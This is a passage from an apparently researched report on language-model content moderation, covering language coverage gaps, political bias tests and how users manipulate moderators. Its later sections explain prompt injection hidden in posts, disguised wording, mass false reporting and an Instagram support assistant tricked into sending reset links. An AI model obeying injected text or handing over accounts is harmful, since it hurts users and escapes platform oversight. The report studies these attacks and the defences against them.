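In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found unequal treatment within English. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective. On a collection of mostly implied stereotypes, OpenAI's service missed 53% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. On short posts with explicit language, it missed 9% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless ones.

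The services relied heavily on words that name a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half of the statements were hateful. The team also took neutral sentences and changed only the group, much as Fasching and Lelkes did with insults. Every service gave higher hate scores to sentences mentioning gay people and other sexual minorities than to the same sentences about the majority, but terms for Latino people often got lower scores than terms for white people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased overall.

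Two of the researchers read a sample of the wrongly flagged posts. They attributed 10% of the sampled errors from OpenAI's service to reclaimed slurs, 7% to dialect and 6% to posts that opposed hate speech. These percentages are shares of the errors, not the rates at which the service misjudged each kind of post. Sabadin and colleagues report such rates for the smaller version of Qwen3Guard, which flagged 52% of harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs and about two-thirds of sentences that, like the bus post, quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it.

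A platform can't add an exception for reclaimed slurs to these fixed-category services. It can give one to a language model, but the model may not apply it. Even a model that follows the exception may be unable to determine whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets, because posts often don't include that information.

The best-known evidence on dialect is about older classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. A prompt could give a language model the same information, but the platform would have to guess the author's dialect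 and would sometimes guess wrong.

### What does covering 98% of people online mean?

Meta says that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. That figure is a share of people, not of languages, so someone in Peru who speaks both Spanish and Quechua could count towards the 98% because of Spanish, even if the systems can't read their posts in Quechua.

Meta also doesn't define "cover". It could mean that the model was trained on some text in a language, that it returns a verdict on posts in that language, or that it met an accuracy target. PolyGuard covers Arabic and Hindi in the first two senses, since its developers trained it on both, yet it could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones in either. Meta says its systems understand regional slang and code words too, but its example, the fake sporting-goods shop, has little to do with language. Meta gives no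 accuracy figure for any language.

Meta's overall error figures are too broad to test the employees' complaint, reported by Dupré, that the systems struggle with nuance outside English. If 1% of posts are in a particular language, an increase in that language's error rate from 10% to 40% would raise the overall rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

Civil society groups have documented serious failures outside English, mostly with older software. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) records a panel at which Marwa Fatafta, of the digital-rights group Access Now, described several in the Middle East. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in 2021, Meta had software to detect hate speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta later added Hebrew classifiers, but Fatafta said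 they were still poorly trained when the war began in October 2023.

Fatafta also said that software removing Arabic posts as terrorist content was wrong 77% of the time, but did not explain how anyone had measured this. Facebook's automatic translation once turned a Palestinian construction worker's "good morning" into a threat to attack people. Israeli police detained and questioned him for several hours.

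APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from a network of digital-rights groups, describes similar neglect. Facebook had only two reviewers for Sinhala content when anti-Muslim posts spread in Sri Lanka before the 2018 riots, according to a consultancy the company later hired. In India in 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination. Some of the 22 were in English and the rest in Indian languages, so language may not explain all the approvals.

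### Better than no moderation?

The Hebrew case also supports using language models. A model that can read Hebrew can apply an existing policy to Hebrew posts without a new set of labelled examples. In nine of the eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, PolyGuard missed less than 6% of the hate. A platform with no Hebrew classifier and few Hebrew-speaking reviewers would probably miss much more.

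Human moderation outside English has often been thin. One specialist told Shahid and colleagues that a large company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Another said a company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Tonneau and colleagues estimate from the staffing Twitter reported in 2023 that hate speech in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost entirely unmoderated. Spanish was one of the languages Perspective handled best, so better software alone would not have solved the problem in Spanish.

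Software can still help the reviewers a platform has. In the same study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that older classifiers scored highest. Reviewers who know the language could therefore read the highest-scoring posts first and make the decisions themselves. Under the study's assumptions, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

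Letting a poor model remove posts by itself could be worse than neglecting a language. Speakers of a neglected language get little protection from abuse, but their ordinary posts stay up. If the platform then introduces a model that can't tell abuse from ordinary speech in that language, they may lose posts without becoming much safer. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak those languages.

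### Figures that would settle the question

A platform would need to publish two error rates for each language and major dialect: the share of harmless posts that its system wrongly flags and the share of violations that it misses. It should also publish the number of posts behind each rate, and the same rates for native-speaking reviewers judging the same posts. The posts should come from real users or native writers, not from translation, and the platform should report separate results for posts that mix languages and for posts that don't use a language's usual alphabet. If Meta's model made no more errors of either kind in Tamil than Tamil-speaking reviewers did, that would support Meta's claim to cover Tamil.

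Small samples would produce misleading rankings of languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and a platform tested 100 posts in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about nine percentage points on average by chance alone. With about 200 posts per language, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20% instead of 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% with the same probability would take about 800 posts per language.

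Using 200 posts for each kind of error in each of the roughly 80 languages that Meta's older systems covered would require about 32,000 labelled posts. A platform would have to search through many more to find enough violations, but a company of Meta's size could afford this. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets for a single study.

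## Do language models favour one political side when they moderate?

A moderator that handles every language equally well can still be easier on one political party than on another. Most large language models give left-of-centre answers to political questions, and researchers can make a model moderate like a partisan by adding a short description to its prompt. There is much less evidence on how unsteered models treat matching posts about opposing parties. The few direct tests mostly cover older models, and their results don't all agree.

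### The swap test

The clearest way to test a moderator for political bias is to change only the party or group that a post names and see whether the verdict changes. For example, "Republicans are too stupid to vote" can be paired with "Democrats are too stupid to vote." An impartial moderator gives both posts the same verdict, whether the platform bans or allows insults about people's politics.

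For *N* pairs, the gap is

gap = (*R* − *D*) / *N*,

where *R* is the number of pairs in which the moderator flags only the Republican version, and *D* the number in which it flags only the Democratic one. Pairs in which it flags both or neither make no difference.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs, and the moderator flags both versions of 100 pairs, only the Republican version of 50, and only the Democratic version of 20. It has flagged 150 Republican versions and 120 Democratic ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. If each of the 70 split verdicts were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

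Which side this favours depends on what the researcher changed in the posts. If the posts insult the party they name, the moderator in this example protects Republicans better and restricts their critics more. If the researcher had changed the author's party instead, the same gap would count against Republicans. As in other tests of consistency, the pairs should include harmless remarks as well as insults.

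Swapping the political side named in a post is a fair test of bias only when party is irrelevant to the rule. Replacing Joe Biden with Donald Trump in "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" makes a true statement false, so a misinformation rule should produce different verdicts. Many political insults also have no exact counterpart for the other side.

### Political questionnaires measure something else

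Researchers often study models' politics by asking for their opinions. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that matches voters with parties. Every model leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. On a scale where 0% is the centre of the German parliament and 100% its left edge, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% and the largest averaged 22%.

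*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that most leading models lean left of centre, but that the evidence on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, is mixed. Some evaluations found that Grok also leans left, while another found that it was the only one of eight models to lean right.

None of this shows how a model enforces a rule. Exler and colleagues asked the model to evaluate political statements "with your opinion", whereas a moderation prompt supplies a policy and asks whether a post breaks it. A model can apply a rule unevenly even if its political answers are moderate, and strong political views don't necessarily stop a person from applying one fairly. Opinions probably matter most when the policy is vague, such as when it bans "hateful" posts without defining the word.

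### What a political persona changes

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's stated politics also changes its moderation in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They started with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Six open models took on these personas one at a time and answered the Political Compass Test, whose 62 questions place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the team selected 400 personas with extreme results and had the model judge the same content while taking on each persona in turn.

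Adding a persona barely changed overall accuracy for most models. On 10,000 statements, Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 78.0% and 78.3%. One small model that also reads images did worse with personas, falling from 63.8% to 57.3% on a set of memes.

The personas differed in ways the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the statements when it had a libertarian-left persona and 31.5% when it had an authoritarian-right one. The team then gave the three text-only models 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Human labellers had classified all the posts as hateful, so the share a model flagged is also its recall. The table shows results for four of the seven groups.

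| Target of the attack | Llama 8B, left personas | Llama 8B, right personas | Llama 70B, left personas | Llama 70B, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With left-wing personas, the smaller Llama model caught more attacks, whoever the target was. With personas from either side, the larger Llama caught more attacks on the persona's own side and missed more attacks on its opponents, as did Qwen2.5-32B. This is weak evidence that size causes the behaviour, because it comes from only one smaller model and two larger ones, and only the two Llamas belong to the same family.

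The experiment shows that a few words in a prompt can give a moderator a partisan lean that an ordinary accuracy check would miss. It doesn't show how a model leans by default, because the political results compare left personas with right ones and not with the same model without a persona. Comparing the table's rows doesn't show a default lean either, since the posts attacking liberals were different from those attacking Republicans. All of these posts were hateful, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a partisan persona would remove legitimate political speech.

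The personas were also deliberately extreme. A platform is unlikely to tell its moderator to be a committed partisan, but it might write "you moderate a progressive community" or "you protect traditional values" without expecting the wording to affect which insults the model catches.

### Tests of models without a persona

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closest to running a swap test of default models in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments from news sites, using the template "In a discussion about *Something*, *Someone* commented". They filled in the template with wording about Democrats, Republicans or a neutral topic, and asked three models to rate the comment's toxicity. The table shows how many more comments each model wrongly flagged with the Democratic and Republican introductions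 than with the neutral one.

| Model | Democratic wording | Republican wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 53 |

All three models made more mistakes with the Republican wording, but the largest gap between the parties was 44 comments, or less than one percentage point. GPT-4 Turbo's gap of eight comments could be due to chance. It is also unclear whom the gap harms. A model might have overprotected Republicans by mistaking a harmless remark for an attack on them, or penalised them by mistaking it for a hostile remark by a Republican.

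In an earlier test, described by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the researcher David Rozado examined OpenAI's moderation system as it stood in January 2023. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, the system was far more likely to flag negative comments about Democrats than about Republicans. That system is now several generations old, and in Fasching and Lelkes' later comparison, scores for attacks on ideological groups varied widely between systems.

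There is much more data on a related task, in which a model labels a sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the politician it names. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences in six languages and collected nearly 25 million labels from seven models. The label should have depended only on the sentence, but it often changed with the name. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre received more favourable labels than those of the right and far right. The effect was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

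*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found bias in the same direction with Austrian parties. Models labelled a statement more positively when the name of the Greens or the Social Democrats was added to it, and more negatively when the name of the centre-right or far-right party was added. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the parties at the two extremes.

These studies are good evidence that political names affect models' judgments, but they don't show which side would benefit in moderation. A model that rates sentences about a far-right politician as more negative might also flag those sentences as abuse more readily, which would protect the politician. Elbouanani and colleagues partly corrected the effect of real names by replacing them with plausible invented ones, which made the labels more consistent. A platform could do the same before applying a rule about insults,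 but not before checking a factual claim about a real person.

Other tests have found no consistent lean. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models judged whether real statements by American politicians were true or false. GPT-4's false-positive rates were 6.3% for Democrats' statements and 5.7% for Republicans', while GPT-3.5's were 12.9% and 15.8%. The two parties had made different statements, so this isn't a swap test, but a strong shared lean would probably have produced larger gaps in the same direction. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared models' labels with those of people from different demographic groups, though not different parties. How often a model agreed with a person depended mainly on how ambiguous the text was, not on the person's group.

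### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

Public accusations of bias usually rest on outcomes: one side loses more posts or accounts than the other. Unequal treatment, which a swap test measures, is a different thing. The share of a group's posts that a moderator flags is

*vr* + (1 − *v*)*w*,

where *v* is the share of the group's posts that break the rules, *r* is the share of those violations that the moderator catches, and *w* is the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags. Even if *r* and *w* are the same for two groups, the outcomes will differ when *v* does. In the invented example below, supporters of party B break the rules three times as often as supporters of party A.

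| | Posts that break the rules | Violations caught | Innocent posts flagged | All posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Party B, treated the same | 6% | 80% | 1% | 5.7% |
| Party B, with equal outcomes | 6% | 27% | 1% | 2.6% |

If the moderator treats both parties equally, party B's supporters lose more than twice as many posts as party A's. To equalise the outcomes without removing more posts by party A's supporters that break no rules, the moderator would have to ignore almost three-quarters of the violations by party B's supporters.

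In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) found this problem in real data. From October 2020, they followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump, and half had shared one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to Mosleh's (2024) *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. But the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

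The team also calculated that a politically neutral rule would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. The rule gave every link to a site that a balanced panel of Democrats and Republicans distrusted a 1% risk of suspension. The real ratio was 4.4, though Techdirt calls the two results nearly identical. The remaining difference doesn't prove bias, because the 1% was only an assumption and Twitter also suspended people for reasons other than misinformation. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out bias either. They add that their users were not typical of Americans in general and that the pattern could differ in another period.

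Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to other people's posts, provides a check that doesn't rely on professional fact-checkers. X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that met the standard for publication, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, even though Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of posts on X.

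Volunteers choose which posts to annotate, so their choices could account for part of the gap. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that note writers pick Republican posts more often, whereas requesters disproportionately pick Democratic ones. *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among requested posts, those by Republicans are more likely to receive a note. This could be because more of those posts are misleading or because writers prefer to annotate them. But the requirement for cross-party approval widened the gap, when it should have narrowed it if the writers' preferences were the whole explanation.

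Language models that check facts on X produce the same kind of gap. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service. Both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, even though Grok's users were mostly Republican and Perplexity's mostly Democratic. But the two services agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false.

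A partisan difference in breaking one rule also can't explain how a platform enforces another. *F*** You Biden* (2026) measured toxic language on X instead of misinformation. Republican posts were more toxic than Democratic ones, while Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies, but both differences were negligible. If a platform removed four times as many Republican posts as Democratic posts for abusive language, figures on misinformation couldn't justify the gap.

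### Can a neutral moderator enforce a slanted rule?

Critics can accept all of this and still object that somebody had to decide what counts as misinformation. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* raises the objection that the category is vague and contested, and could easily serve as a cover for bias. A language model that follows such a definition perfectly will reproduce any slant in it.

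Mosleh and colleagues anticipated this and supplemented the fact-checkers' ratings with ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties, and then from only the Republicans in that group. The Trump group still shared more links to sites that the raters distrusted. This is a strong answer to the claim that liberal fact-checkers created the difference, but a weaker one to the broader complaint that a platform chose to punish this kind of behaviour rather than another kind more common on the left. The ratings also covered whole websites, not the individual stories that people shared.

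Politically balanced panels often disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans, Democrats and independents labelled the same comments about LGBTQ+ people under the same guidelines, but disagreed about which were positive and which were negative. The researchers then trained models on each group's labels. The model trained on Republicans' labels could reproduce some raters' opposition to including transgender people. A platform that tested this model against Republicans' labels would mark as correct decisions that many Democrats would consider wrong, and the reverse would be true of a model trained and tested on Democrats' labels.

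A swap test can't detect any of this. Suppose a platform bans posts that deny a transgender person's gender identity. The moderator could pass every swap test by applying the ban identically to Democrats and Republicans, but conservatives would probably still have written most of the removed posts. The platform may have good reasons for the rule, but it has to defend the rule as a choice of values rather than by pointing to the moderator's neutrality.

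### Who could set a lean deliberately?

The company that makes a model can influence its politics through the examples and ratings it uses in training. Someone with access to a model's internal workings can also change its politics directly. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening the pattern in one direction made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, while strengthening it in the other produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Removing the pattern did not reliably make the text neutral.

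Tam's experiment was about text that the model wrote, and the same adjustment may not change its moderation decisions to the same extent. If it did, the change would be hard to spot because the prompt and the published policy would stay the same. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that it aims for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. That aim covers the chatbot's answers, but a customer can still give OpenAI's models a one-sided moderation policy.

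A platform's owner has simpler methods, such as rewriting the prompt, adding a persona, choosing a different model or changing the standard of truth. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's work with independent fact-checkers and announced a system of notes written by users (LSE USAPP, 2025). The results from X suggest that this change may not equalise the treatment of the two parties' supporters, if Meta expected it to. Even when the rules are even-handed, staff may doubt how they are applied. Some Meta employees have warned of political consequences from the company's AI moderation, and Meta replies that the same rules apply to everyone.

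A government can influence moderation without writing a prompt. Florida and Texas tried to do so by law, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". In a response covered by Tech Policy Press, scientists relied on Mosleh and colleagues' findings. An inquiry doesn't order a company to favour either side, but if officials treat unequal suspensions as proof of bias, a company's safest course may be to equalise the numbers. Where the two sides break a rule at different rates, that requires applying the rule differently to each side.

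### How could a user tell?

Users can sometimes test for political bias by swapping one side's content for the other's. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning about similar links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) records the incident and OpenAI's explanation that it was a technical glitch. This was a link warning in a chatbot, not a decision about a user's post, but anyone could have checked for the difference by trying both links.

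Smaller biases are much harder to find. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a researcher would need about 600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 3 percentage points. The platform would probably suspend a user who posted that many political insults before the test was finished. The results would also be unreliable, because other users might report one version and not the other, and the platform may consider the account's earlier posts.

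A researcher with access to the model and the prompt avoids these problems. They can run the same pairs through the system repeatedly, including after every change of model, policy or owner. If the gap moves from zero to 3 points overnight, something in the system has changed, but the verdicts alone won't show whether the cause was a bug, new training data or an instruction from the owner.

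## How easily can users manipulate a language-model moderator?

A platform's owner can change a moderator's verdicts by rewriting the prompt. Users can't rewrite the prompt, but they write much of the text that goes into it, and some of that text is meant to mislead. They can disguise what a post says, hide instructions to the model inside it, file false reports against innocent people, or deceive the assistant that handles support requests and appeals. In tests, the better models resist most single attempts, but they still fail often enough that a platform should not let a model alone decide to close an account or give someone access to it.

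### Disguised wording

People evade word filters by changing how they write a word. Language models can often recognize the altered words, but not reliably. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts. They changed the appearance of some characters in 980 posts and compared each model's verdicts on the original and altered versions, in about 177,000 pairs. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

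Disguising harmful posts is therefore unfair to other users as well as unsafe. A person who knows how to disguise an insult may keep a post that would be removed if it were written plainly. Harmless posts that use unusual characters also become more likely to be removed, especially if the platform responds to evasion by flagging more posts.

When the posts were changed, the models' overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, but they kept only 75.7% of the verdicts that had been correct on the original posts. For example, a model that judged 60 of 100 original posts correctly would keep about 45 of those correct verdicts and gain about 10 new ones. It would have only five fewer correct verdicts, but at least 25 verdicts would have changed. Some of the labels treated as correct were debatable, since the people who checked them often disagreed before settling on a final version.

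Two human annotators, shown the altered characters one at a time, identified the original in 99.13% of cases. This suggests that a human reviewer would usually know what a disguised post said, although the test didn't measure moderation. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports F1 scores of 85.8% and 81.2% for two classifiers on 3,000 tweets with random extra characters, at a rate of 15%. Random typing errors in tweets are very different from deliberate disguise in Chinese, so we can't tell from these results whether classifiers or language models are harder to fool.

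### Instructions inside a post

Prompt injection means placing text in content so that a model treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the policy and the post under review in the same stream of text, and can misjudge which parts have authority. The stream can also include the account's name, biography and recent posts, as in Liu and colleagues' sample prompt, and the user wrote those too.

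Language models are vulnerable to instructions inserted in a post because they can follow instructions written in ordinary prose. An ordinary classifier doesn't follow instructions, although strange text can still distort its score. A human reviewer who found a note to the moderator in a post would probably be suspicious of it.

If a prompt injection works, its author escapes a rule that everyone else has to follow. On a platform that judges posts in batches, where neighbouring posts already influence each verdict, an instruction in one post might also change the verdicts on other people's posts.

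### Ranking instructions by authority

Developers try to prevent this by training models to give some instructions priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI uses. Instructions from the company that provides the model come first, followed by those of the developer who builds a service on it, then those of the user, and finally any text that the model gets from outside tools. The model should work down this list. If *B* is the set of responses that higher-ranking instructions still allow, and *C* is the set that the next instruction asks for, then

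new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Moderation needs a stricter rule under which a post has no power to instruct the model, even on matters the policy leaves open, so the platform has to state this rule in its own instructions. Ranking instructions also doesn't help with a post that misdescribes its own purpose, because the post contains false evidence rather than an order. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with such posts.

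Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against another model that kept revising its attacks based on which ones failed. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, the trained model followed the higher-ranking instructions 88.2% of the time, compared with 63.8% before training.

The remaining 11.8% is not a failure rate for moderation, because the training used simple tasks, such as keeping a password secret, and left out tasks whose results a program could not check objectively. Judging a borderline post is such a task. A low failure rate per attempt can also mislead when people can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 11.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 71% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a platform can limit how many a user gets.

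*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) examines why these failures happen. A model may overlook an instruction or mistake its source, resolve a conflict wrongly, or reason correctly and still give an answer that violates the ranking of instructions. The mix of failures varied widely across the three reasoning models studied, and with the task and the length of the text. A platform that has fixed the problem for one model therefore has to test again when it changes supplier.

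Neumann and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't guarantee how a moderator will behave and that language models should only assist people's decisions. This is persuasive for closing accounts but harder to accept for every spam comment, where human reviewers also make mistakes and the platform can easily reverse a wrong decision.

### False reports in large numbers

A group of users can agree to report somebody for violations that never happened. They don't have to deceive the model about any particular post, because the reports determine which posts it examines. If a moderator wrongly flags a share *w* of innocent posts, and the reports cause it to examine *n* of one person's posts, the chance of at least one wrongful flag is

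1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

assuming that the errors are independent. At Gemini's rate of about 1.5% in the Bluesky experiment, somebody with 10 posts under review would have a 14% chance of at least one wrongful flag, and somebody with 100 would have a 78% chance. A user with no organised enemies might never have a post reviewed. The moderator could treat every post identically and still produce an unfair result, because one side chose which posts it saw.

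This problem disappears if the moderator reads every post, whether or not it has been reported. A worse one arises if the platform treats the number of reports as evidence, because a large enough group can then get a person removed from the site. False reports also fill the queue and delay help for people reporting real abuse.

A language model could handle mass reporting better than a team of people, if the platform saves its verdicts. Ten reports of one post, sent to ten reviewers, create ten opportunities for a mistake. A saved verdict stays the same however many people complain, and the platform can choose to reopen the case only when a report contains new information. The platform can also withhold the number of reports from the model and examine groups of accounts that always report together. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to stop processing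 reports, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

### The Instagram support assistant

In spring 2026, intruders took over thousands of Instagram accounts by misusing an AI support tool. The tool, High Touch Support, helped locked-out users and could have password reset links emailed to them. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person supplied belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore get reset links for other people's accounts, then log in to any account without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Once logged in, they could potentially see private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

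The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people. The New York Times reported that the flaw had affected about 34,000 accounts and that intruders had compromised roughly 20,000 of them, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). In its letter, Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners.

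People disagree about whether the AI was at fault. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot, while Meta says that the tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the case barely counted as prompt injection, and said a company shouldn't connect a support bot to a process that lets it give away an account in one step. Under either explanation, the missing protection was an ordinary check outside the model, which Meta could have required no matter how a user worded the request.

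A human support worker with the same faulty system could have made the same mistake. But the tool was available to anyone at any hour, and the breach affected an average of more than 450 accounts a day for over six weeks. Meta had announced in March that its AI could prevent account takeovers by noticing a suspicious combination of events, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change. BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records, quotes the announcement.

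An intruder can also get the real owner punished. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. The article doesn't connect this case to the support tool, and Meta said that its older systems had made the bans the New York Times asked about. Still, the case shows why a moderator needs to know who controlled an account when a post appeared, and why [recovering a hijacked account] matters to due process.

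An assistant that handles appeals has a similar weakness, because it reads an account of the facts from someone who wants a particular result. If it can restore posts on its own, people who lie convincingly may do better than honest people who write badly.

### Which defences work?

A platform can make injection harder by putting the policy in a higher-ranking message, marking the post clearly as material to judge, and accepting only a fixed set of labels as output, but the post is still part of the model's input. *Case as Judge* removes more of the risk because no language model classifies the post after the software has retrieved the precedents, which leaves no model at that stage to follow an instruction in the post. Disguised wording could still cause the software to retrieve the wrong cases.

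Another option is to have a separate model look for manipulation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 of these guard models, which developers mainly use to check conversations with chatbots. On an English set of prompt injections, the paper's own small model caught 88% and a larger model caught 90%. The 88% may be inflated, because the English set is a translation of a Russian one that overlapped with the small model's training data. The small model also did worse on heavily disguised text.

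A guard adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the moderator. If each misses 12% of attacks independently, both will miss about 1.4%, but if they miss the same ones, the figure stays at 12%. Two models from the same supplier, or with similar training, may well fail on the same attacks. A guard can also flag harmless posts, such as a security researcher's warning that quotes an injection. Flagged posts should therefore go to a human reviewer instead of being removed automatically.

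Limiting what an assistant can do protects users even when the model fails. The assistant can collect information and propose a password reset, while ordinary software checks the email address and refuses the reset if it doesn't match. For an appeal, the assistant can summarise the objection and recommend an outcome, but a person should approve anything that is hard to undo. These checks take time, and a locked-out owner will find them annoying. Limiting the assistant is still the most dependable of these defences, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a manipulator will write.

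Human review works best on patterns that no single case reveals, such as a burst of reports against one person or many password resets to new addresses. But human reviewers can also be deceived, and they can't read everything. Kath, Badhe and colleagues recommend testing systems continuously with simulated attacks in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). They note that language models also help abusers produce large amounts of varied material, so defences that once worked may stop working.

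### Do published rules help people evade them?

Due process requires rules that users can know in advance, but detailed rules may show abusers where the limits are. Platforms often respond by publishing only part of what they enforce. Bluesky, for example, doesn't disclose the detailed rules that its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had to give their models rules from Hive's software. Neumann and colleagues note that volunteer moderators may also want to keep their prompts private, for fear that users could get around them more easily.

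Some disclosures help abusers more than others. A list of banned words shows exactly which spellings to avoid. A rule against insulting people with slurs, with an exception for quoting them in condemnation, reveals much less about how to evade moderation, and someone who reads it and stops using slurs as insults has obeyed it. Language models can enforce such a rule, which makes it easier for platforms to be open. Disclosing the signals that reveal a fake shop or a group of false reporters could immediately help fraudsters avoid detection, and honest users have little need to know them.

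Keeping the rules secret is also a weak protection against determined abusers, who can open new accounts and see which posts survive. It can leave honest users knowing less about the rules than abusers do, because honest users can't safely experiment when every mistake may count against their only account.

Developers can also train models to resist attackers who know the rules. In Guo and colleagues' training, the attacking model saw the higher-ranking instructions in full, and the defending model still learned to resist more of its attacks. Some disclosures can still do harm, particularly with scams, where a few hours' advantage can cost victims money. This supports publishing the rules and their exceptions but sharing detection signals only with auditors. Whether to publish the exact prompt is harder to decide, because it can contain both rules and detection signals.

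## Do a model's explanations give the real reasons for a decision?

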